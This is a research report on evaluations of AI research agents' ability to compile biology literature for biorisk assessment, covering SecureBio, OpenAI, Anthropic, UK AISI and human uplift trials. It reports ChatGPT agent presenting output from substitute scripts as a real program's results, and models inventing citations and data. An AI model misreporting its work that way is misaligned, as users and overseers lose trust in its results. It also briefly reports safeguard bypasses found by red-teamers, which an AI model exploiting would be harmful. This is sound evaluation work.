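Most of OpenAI's biology tests in 2025 used self-contained questions, so they couldn't measure how well an agent compiles a scattered literature. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, came closest to measuring this. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, eight SecureBio staff compared it with o3, using a helpful-only version, which has no training to refuse dangerous requests. The agent did about as well as o3 on tasks where finding and analysing many sources made little difference, and better on tasks where it helped. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI provided access and published the results in its system card, without stating whether it paid for the work.

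### Ten questions from the literature

SecureBio's World-Class Biology is a set of very hard questions that experienced biologists wrote to test knowledge only a few scientists have. SecureBio treats them as a harmless stand-in for riskier tasks. For this comparison, it picked ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. Each answer either appeared in a single publication or had to come from a specific set of them. ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

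With only ten questions, four correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%, and a model with o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model of equal ability but with different strengths would probably do better than o3 on them.

SecureBio's virology questions help to check whether the choice of questions explains the whole improvement. If it did, the agent should have improved somewhat on these questions too. SecureBio gave it 15 that were chosen in the same way (o3 got each of them right in at most three runs out of ten), and the agent got none right. If the agent's four correct answers had fallen at random among the 25 hard questions, the chance that all four would be among the ten literature questions is about 1.7% (210 of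 the 12,650 ways to pick four questions from 25).

The virology questions were also poorly suited to a search engine. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to find on the internet, and that many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge. An agent whose advantage is searching should gain little on such questions. But the two sets differ in other ways too, such as the images included in many of the virology questions.

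OpenAI doesn't say whether o3 could search the web during its ten runs. If it couldn't, the gap between 4 and 1.5 measures the value of searching at all, rather than the more interesting value of searching more persistently.

SecureBio had also planned to ask five hard and five easy questions from each of two other sets, one on practical work with human pathogens and one on general molecular biology. Around that time, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single reasoning step, which usually lasted about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, which spoiled this part of the test. Staff were typing the questions into ChatGPT, so they were testing whatever version OpenAI was running that day. The result happens to look a bit like a comparison of the agent with and without browsing, since it lost its advantage when it stopped running long searches.

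The agent also attempted a few tasks with software. It got a perfect score on a routine DNA design problem in nearly every run. It partly succeeded at a hazardous task, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In another task, it could not install or run the program it needed, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results, much as o3 had done.

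### Days saved and months lost

Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave accurate citations and web addresses more reliably than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to find. They also found that it could cover background, experimental design and practical details in one request. Information in obscure publications takes the most effort to compile, so the finding about citations is more important than its brief mention in the system card suggests. But the virologists reported an impression rather than an error count. Fan and colleagues counted many unsupported claims in reports from OpenAI's earlier agent, so a model could improve on its predecessors and still get many citations wrong.

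SecureBio saw the same weakness in a newer model. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with early versions of GPT-5.5 during a week of access in April 2026. According to SecureBio, the model collated complex procedures from the literature for growing stem cells, and noted where the articles differed or were uncertain. But it occasionally made a claim that the cited paper did not support. When the scientists asked follow-up questions, it repeated the false conclusion until they pointed out the error. A novice would probably have missed the error and taken the repetition as confirmation.

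OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each and fill in a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did best on tasks that required only an answer, such as retrieving and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where it performed close to the level of a specialist. It did worse when it had to operate tools or websites, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

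The experts thought that the agent could compress "days of research into minutes" by consolidating knowledge about methods and equipment. This is the clearest statement from outside OpenAI that such an agent reduces the work of compiling technical literature. But nobody timed the work or ran a comparison group that used a search engine. The experts also already knew the subject, so they could spot a useful answer much faster than a beginner could.

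The outside assessors expected the model to help graduate students and researchers changing fields the most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the ability to judge the answers. Some details the model gave were wrong, and these errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The assessors were more worried about a novice with resources who kept trying.

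Whether the agent saves time overall depends on how often these errors happen. Suppose it saves someone five days of reading, but an error they don't notice wastes 60 days in the laboratory. The agent then saves them time on average only if it adds fewer than one unnoticed error in every twelve projects. (Only additional errors count, because people who read the papers themselves also make mistakes.) Experienced users will catch more of the errors before acting on them, which fits the experts' view of who would benefit most.

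Signature Science, the national security firm that had tested deep research in February, also assessed ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had its specialists design scenarios about new biological threats and try them on a version without safeguards. They found that the model could effectively synthesise published work on the subject but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, with designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous. In February, no scenario had reached High or Critical. For July, OpenAI reports only that none reached Critical, so some may have been High.

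These results suggest that the agent had become noticeably better at collecting published information but had improved much less at adding to it. However, nearly all of them come from short sessions with a handful of people, and OpenAI wrote the published account.

### Outside views of the High rating

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High risk. She praised the company for acting before it had definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed system card. She worked from OpenAI's own documents, so her article is an opinion on the policy and adds no evidence about what the agent could do. She left several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist attack and how quickly OpenAI would notice someone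 misusing the agent.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to test the safeguards, using questions OpenAI supplied. The UK institute could also see some material hidden from ordinary users, such as the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks, meaning ways of asking that work across many forbidden questions. OpenAI says it fixed all seven and would give the institute the updated system to test again. FAR.AI, a safety research group, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three ways to get past some, but not all, layers of protection. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the protections depended heavily on one kind of monitoring.

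These tests matter for compilation because the outside scientists mostly worked with versions that did not refuse, so their findings apply to an ordinary user only if that user can get past the safeguards. The British team got past them seven times before launch, though with inside information and a lot of skill.

### Is dispersed knowledge becoming easier to use?

Other assessors looked at AI systems in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. In one test, the model has to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, by identifying the right DNA sequences, retrieving them from online databases and assembling them in a file. In the harder version, the testers do not tell the model which sequences it needs or where to find them.

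By late 2025, models could retrieve the sequences even in the harder version. They still struggled to complete the whole design and, for example, joined sequences in the wrong order. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* nevertheless estimates that AI assistance might cut this work from weeks to days, mainly because agents can retrieve information from several sources, synthesise it and use specialised software. The estimate is close to the seven experts' judgement about ChatGPT agent, and the institute designed its own tests. But the report gives no timed comparison to support it, and the institute withholds the details of its riskier tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how realistic those tasks are.

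The institute also compared non-experts who used AI models to write a virology protocol with others who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds differ from probability because they are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. That would still be a large effect, though on a written task.

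The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar view from published research. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state that the independent experts had full discretion over its content. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they write that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise by "combining and interpreting existing complex information on the Internet" and tailoring advice to a harmful purpose. This is almost exactly a reduction in the effort of compiling literature. However, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that they find substantial uncertainty about how far these abilities increase the real risk, because producing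 a weapon also involves practical barriers. Since the report summarises existing evidence, its agreement with the British institute doesn't count as another measurement.

RAND, an American research organisation, was more definite in August 2026. Steph Guerra, who led its study of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, said in RAND's announcement (2026) that AI "is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers" that have kept such attacks out of reach for most people. On a RAND podcast (2026) in October, she worried that more people would be able to reach the required level of expertise. But she told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

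The RAND study is a plan for defence and doesn't measure how much any barrier has fallen. To counter compilation, it recommends systems that can recognise when activities that look harmless separately form a warning sign together, and it recommends that companies and governments share these warnings. OpenAI had already considered the problem of recognising such patterns among its own users. A person who spreads questions across several companies' agents would be even harder to notice, because no single company would see the whole pattern.

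RAND has also tested agents itself, although on a slightly different skill. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on seven models access to the web and asked them which specialised biology software suited a given job. Many scored around 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a specific design problem and they had to work out which function it required, even after the researchers allowed for refusals, which were common among the closed commercial models.

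The study tested how agents chose and used software, so it provides little evidence about compiling papers, although research agents can have similar trouble judging whether a study fits the user's case. Lee and colleagues also found that giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help them operate the software, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what information an agent would need.

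### What the tests leave out

Ho and Berg wrote their criticism a month before ChatGPT agent appeared, after examining what eight AI companies had published. Their main complaint about standard question sets is that models quickly reach the top scores, and nobody knows what those scores mean for the real risk. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much, but a high score is ambiguous because real projects involve complications that the questions leave out.

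World-Class Biology seems to be going the same way. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the summer of 2026, the newest model scored 68% on the set, higher than any human expert who had taken it. SecureBio controlled the method, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. SecureBio's scientists still thought that a person had to supply judgement and perspective that the model lacked.

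The critics also object to secrecy. Ho and Berg cite an Anthropic trial in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, and the company had not explained whether a score above 100% was possible. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test could help an attacker, but explaining the scale would not have helped anyone build a weapon. SecureBio's ten literature questions are also private, so nobody else can judge whether they resemble the searches that a dangerous project would require.

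Another objection is that none of these assessments tests the physical work, which requires a well-equipped laboratory and manual skill that people acquire only by practice. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. But they accept that written tests can't settle the matter.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that policy should not rely on assessments that lack clear controls and tests resembling real conditions. By that standard, SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent does fairly well on controls, because it used both questions that o3 always answered correctly and questions that o3 usually missed. The sessions with the seven experts had no control.

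In *SecureBio AI*, SecureBio's review of the previous year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) accept the central criticism, calling it "an open question" how scores on such tests translate into real risk. They report that SecureBio's funding includes a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, support from an AI industry forum, government contracts and test licences sold to AI developers. Ho and Berg suggest that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and that people might therefore put more trust in outside assessors such as SecureBio and RAND. This seems right, but an assessor that depends on companies for access and part of its income is only partly independent.

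The assessors are not fully independent of each other either. Coefficient Giving also funds the RAND centre that did both studies, Lee and colleagues thank SecureBio for its advice, and Ho and Berg thank two of its staff for comments on their critique. Several similar opinions from one small field should count for less than the same number from unconnected assessors, though these ties don't make any of them wrong.

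Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg think the tests make it plausible that AI could help amateurs, though they are not strong evidence that it does. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. To learn more, they want studies in which people do real laboratory work. Such studies could still overstate the help from AI if the task was too simple or if the organisers supplied a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, and understate it if the participants had much less time and determination than a real attacker.

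## How have other and later research agents been assessed?

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High risk, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. The rules behind the decision, which Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 protections*, tie each capability threshold to a standard of protection called an AI Safety Level (ASL). All Anthropic's earlier models had ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 should withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states.

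Anthropic's rule requires the higher standard, ASL-3, if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. It reported in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out that Opus 4 could give the kind of help that ASL-3 guards against. Anthropic called applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 proactive and said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. But its own rule already required them for a model it had not cleared, so the decision was less voluntary than "proactive" suggests.

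The protections come close to treating compilation as the danger. Anthropic aims to block help with "extended, end-to-end" work on such weapons that goes beyond what people could do without language models, but not single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1958 rule did the reverse. Anthropic's approach works fairly well for research agents, because one report can contain a whole chain of steps. It works less well against a user who collects single facts over many sessions, and OpenAI had the same worry about its own monitors.

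None of the biology tests listed for Opus 4 is named as a literature review. They include expert red teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and a trial with human participants. The trial used Claude with its safeguards removed, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It lists no such trial for the other six, which include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. (OpenAI published its experiment with ChatGPT agent that same month, so its entry dated quickly.)

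### Testing with search turned on

In 2026, Anthropic came much closer to testing a research agent. In June, the company released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had new classifiers that restrict advanced biology. Claude Mythos 5 was for approved users, some of whom could use its full abilities in biology.

Anthropic assessed the model against two thresholds:

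- **CB-1** means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- **CB-2** means that it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new ones.

CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold. CB-2 is harder to match with OpenAI's Critical, which a model can reach without replacing any expert.

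In the tests that involved people, participants generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with web search and research tools, which is effectively a deep research agent. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version still refused or held back on a small fraction of tasks, so the results may slightly understate what it could do.

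Anthropic lists no comparison with and without browsing for these tests, so readers cannot tell how much the searching contributed. It also lists no task in which the model reviewed a scattered literature and the result was graded for completeness. The closest evidence comes from expert reviewers who used the model. They praised its command of the literature and its ability to combine different fields, and noted that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models they had tested. Two biology experts rated it as at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist.

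The testers also found invented citations and data, and estimates of the same quantity that changed from one session to the next. The chemists noticed that the model presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from nearby values or made them up. This is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on a compiled report, because the only way to tell these numbers apart was to work them out again. For the engineer with the titanium bracket, it would be like receiving a neat table in which some fatigue strengths came from papers, some were interpolated between two papers, and some were made up. Anthropic doesn't report how often any of this happened, so it doesn't quantify the improvement in citations either.

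The model's results also depended on the user's skill. Anthropic writes that getting the model's best scientific work usually took expertise in both the science and language models, and that its abilities fell rapidly when users steered it badly. If so, a test with expert users overstates what a beginner could get from the same agent, though a beginner might improve with practice.

The automated tests are harder to interpret. On virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with 22.1% for the average expert. OpenAI's 2025 card reported a human average of 40% on its own SecureBio virology questions. The two companies presumably use different questions or mark them differently, so readers can't use these scores to rank their models. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91; Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The 0.77 was lower than the 0.82 scored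 by Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier and generally weaker model. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earn points under the rubric. That is plausible, and it means a falling score on such a task is poor evidence that a model has become safer.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said this was difficult to conclude with full confidence. Two of its reasons directly concern compilation, namely that the model could save even experts substantial time and could combine knowledge across fields in ways relevant to biological weapons. The burden of proof had also shifted by then, so the company would have needed compelling evidence to rate the model lower.

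Anthropic adds that once it has adequate protections in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of its time, since the answer would no longer change what Anthropic does. But outsiders would have less information about what a model of a given strength can do without safeguards, because a developer's tests are often the only public measurement of this. People deciding whether to release a similar model without safeguards would need that information most.

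### Why compiling well did not reach CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Several experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In one exercise on a harmless problem, most of the generalist biologists who used the model outperformed specialists who also had access to it.

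The main evidence on the other side was that the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also had poor judgement, tending to accept whatever plan the user proposed and sometimes carrying out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

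An agent could therefore be excellent at compiling a literature and still stay below CB-2. But recombining published knowledge sometimes produces something new, as it did with Swanson's idea about fish oil. It is hard to say whether a reviewer would have called that idea novel or merely the product of wide reading, and with the threshold this close, the assessment depends a lot on how reviewers make that distinction.

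Anthropic had also changed the threshold shortly before. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi points out that the earlier wording covered a model that significantly helped people develop new weapons, while the new wording covers only one that replaces scarce experts. He thinks this weakens the policy, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for Opus 4.8 but a revision in the policy itself.

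The change matters for Mythos 5 because Anthropic believes the model can probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances. Under the earlier wording, that sounds a lot like crossing the threshold. The new wording is defensible if a shortage of top specialists is the main obstacle. The failure at Stepnogorsk, where the plant's staff needed the designers beside them, gives that idea some support. But other kinds of help could still be important, since a team that already has its specialists could save months by having an agent do their reading.

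Anthropic restricted advanced biology in Fable 5 even though the model was officially below CB-2. Anthropic's own apps send requests that trigger the classifiers to an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The company prioritized wide coverage to launch sooner and said it would work on precision later, which probably meant more false alarms for ordinary biologists in the meantime.

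### Ratings since then

Anthropic gave the same pair of ratings to its next Opus models. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless gave it the wider biological safeguards built for Fable 5. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, released two months apart, therefore have the same ratings but different protections, so readers can't infer a model's protections from its rating alone.

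Comparing each model with a recent one can miss small gains that add up. OpenAI tried to avoid this by fixing its baseline at the tools of 2021. Anthropic's thresholds are fixed descriptions, which helps as long as the company keeps checking new models against them as well as against the previous model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that tested the model before release, METR and Frontier Design. Frontier Design had run the exercise with generalist and specialist biologists for Mythos 5.

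OpenAI later made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model GPT-5.5 further for the life sciences. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model reached the High capability level in biology and chemistry but not Critical. OpenAI didn't repeat its results for other subjects, because the model's abilities there were comparable to those of GPT-5.5. A developer that knows what has changed can reasonably test that and reuse earlier results for the rest.

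The table covers the same four questions for each system. "Not researched" means that this report did not look into the question, and the developer may well have published the answer. The empty rows for Google and xAI therefore do not show that those companies tested less.

| System | Could it search during the tests? | Helpful-only version? | Literature-synthesis task? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
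| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not researched | Safeguards removed in the trial with people | None named as such | ASL-3 as a precaution; threshold not ruled out |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Generally yes in tests with people; no in at least one automated test | Yes in tests of weapons work with people and of known threats | None listed, but reviewers commented on synthesis | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
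| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind-5.5, 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | High; below Critical |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, later Gemini models, Gemini Deep Research | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
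| xAI: Grok models and Grok DeepSearch | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Alibaba Tongyi DeepResearch (open weights) | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

### A model's assessment and a product's

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for deep research and ChatGPT agent assessed products, with the tools that subscribers would use. Most of the later documents assess models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model release, and its policy requires a further analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Both rules refer to models, so a much better search tool for an existing model would not obviously trigger either, though Anthropic could still publish something.

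Conversely, a product can keep its name but get a new model. OpenAI's deep research did, so its 2025 system card no longer describes what subscribers get.

These gaps matter because the software around a model affects how well it performs. Kong and colleagues conclude that how a research system organises its steps, tracks its sources and uses feedback matters as much as the size of the model. The calculation about persistence also suggests that the software matters, since going from ten queries per fact to thirty raised the chance of finding all five facts from 57% to 99%. If the model's developer tested it with ten queries per fact and another company sold it with thirty, the developer would have seen it fail almost half the time at a task the product nearly always completes.

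Anthropic thinks that better prompting and better software around Mythos 5 could probably reduce how often it invents citations and loses track of the user's conditions in long sessions. Anyone who builds on the model can attempt such improvements. Anthropic was therefore right to base its CB-2 decision less on those two weaknesses than on the model's lack of new ideas and poor judgement, which a search layer seems less likely to fix.

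A company that builds a research agent on someone else's model gets some protection without assessing anything itself. If a request sent to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface triggers the classifiers, Anthropic blocks it and returns a reason. By default, Anthropic does not redirect the request to an older model, and the product's developer decides what happens next. But these classifiers cover only what passes through Anthropic's model. In a product that mixes models, as Perplexity's does, one company's model might plan the searches while another's reads the papers, and neither company would necessarily see enough to recognise what the user was doing. The firm that sells the product could see all of it, so it is the natural one to assess and monitor the whole product.

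Open-weight agents such as Tongyi DeepResearch and AREX-2, which anyone can download and run, lack even the inherited protection. Their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but cannot monitor how people use a copy on a private computer, ban a user or limit sensitive answers to approved laboratories. Anthropic has more than 100 security controls to keep its model weights from leaving the company, including limits on how fast data can flow out, whereas open-weight developers publish their weights deliberately. Because they can't take a model back after release, safety depends almost entirely on what they learn beforehand.

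Measurements of this kind were scarce among companies that publish model weights. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies listed no human uplift trial for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI, all of which had released open models. The comparison did not include Alibaba.

AREX-2's reported BrowseComp score is far above that of OpenAI's deep research in early 2025, which OpenAI already considered close to High. This doesn't show that AREX-2 is near the same threshold, because deep research's biology scores owed little to browsing. With 27 billion parameters, AREX-2 probably remembers much less biology than o3 did. It may make up for some of that by looking things up, but finding out how much would require running the same biology tests on it with and without search.

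Such tests would at least be easy to arrange. SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine ChatGPT agent before its release, but they could download an open research agent without permission and test it with any search tools they chose.

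## Do people achieve more with these tools than with a search engine?

Researchers can test an open agent on their own computers, but to measure uplift they have to test what people manage to do with it. They give two groups the same task, and one group can use AI and the internet while the other can use only the internet. The best studies assign people at random, so that neither group is likely to start out much more able than the other.

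In the more recent studies, people with AI did much better on most written and computer tasks, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear difference in how many people completed the work. Only some of the studies let participants use a deep research function. OpenAI's small quiz experiment with ChatGPT agent is still the closest to a direct comparison between a research agent and a search engine, and it found no large effect.

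### Plans on paper

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early comparison that asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some biology training to answer written questions about creating a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. These gains were mild and not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

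If compiling the literature had been holding people back, the students should have gained more than the experts. They gained less, but the differences are so uncertain that this is only weak evidence against the idea. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 was much weaker than current models and Google's deep research product was released more than ten months later.

In 2024, RAND also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

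Anthropic ran its own planning trials in 2025. In March, it reported that novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The gain was larger with Claude Opus 4 in May. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the larger gain contributed to Anthropic's decision to give that model stronger protections. They also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

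Later Anthropic trials tested experts. PhD biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as similar biologists who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 experts, the average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers did not consider even the best plans fully viable. It is unclear whether participants in the 2025 trials could use Claude's Research mode.

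### Long tasks at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

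Participants with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they could ask Gemini Deep Research for one report an hour. The overall results combine all these tools, so they don't reveal how much the reports helped. Here are four of the scores:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% |
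| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The gain is still very large and roughly in line with the UK AI Security Institute's results on written protocols.

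The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. The experts scored 22.2% on virology troubleshooting, for example. The comparison may favor the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

The long virology task is the most interesting of the eight for studying compilation, because it was the only one on which AI did not help. Everyone received the published paper describing the underlying method, so nobody had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding literature to interpreting a paper, and removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on such a task comes from compilation, and a novice who already has the right document gains little from a chatbot.

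However, this was only one task. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions they gave people, and some models refused to help. The large gains on virology troubleshooting also suggest the opposite. SecureBio intended the answers to those questions to be impossible to find online, so AI must have helped mostly through what the models already knew or could work out.

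According to their written answers, 93.5% of participants with AI used it for research, and a quarter rated finding information as its most useful contribution. The researchers also had a language model classify the answers. By its classification, people with AI corrected major errors more often, although the size of that change was very uncertain, and they did not do significantly more independent research. Classifying free text with a language model is a fairly rough measure, so this only hints at why the scores rose.

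The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices with AI beat the models on only a few question sets, most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But that set is public, and the researchers stopped using it early because a few participants found the questions online. Some of the apparent benefit of combining people and models may therefore be due to contamination.

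Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, people with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without it. AI therefore made confidence a slightly better guide to accuracy, but most of the answers people felt certain about were still wrong.

The results for the written questions come from only ten people, although each answered many questions. Some participants had tested language models before and probably used them better than a beginner would. Participants also knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

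### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of practical work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

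The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Participants therefore had to compile some information, though this was probably easy because the procedures are common and there is plenty of material about them online.

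The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. Filters blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with safety classifiers switched off. The choice initially included models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available in August. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

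At least OpenAI and Google offered deep research in their apps by then. Hong and colleagues report how much text each company's models produced, but not how much of it came from deep research, so it is unclear whether anyone used it.

The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site gives these success rates in its summary of the trial:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
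|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Neither this difference nor any in the table is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and this difference is significant. People with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

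The trial was much less informative about the core sequence than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The data are compatible with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.62 times as likely to complete the sequence.

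To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would raise a 20% success rate to about 28%. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though AI may make no difference or even slightly reduce success, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves somewhat less trust than their preregistered comparison.

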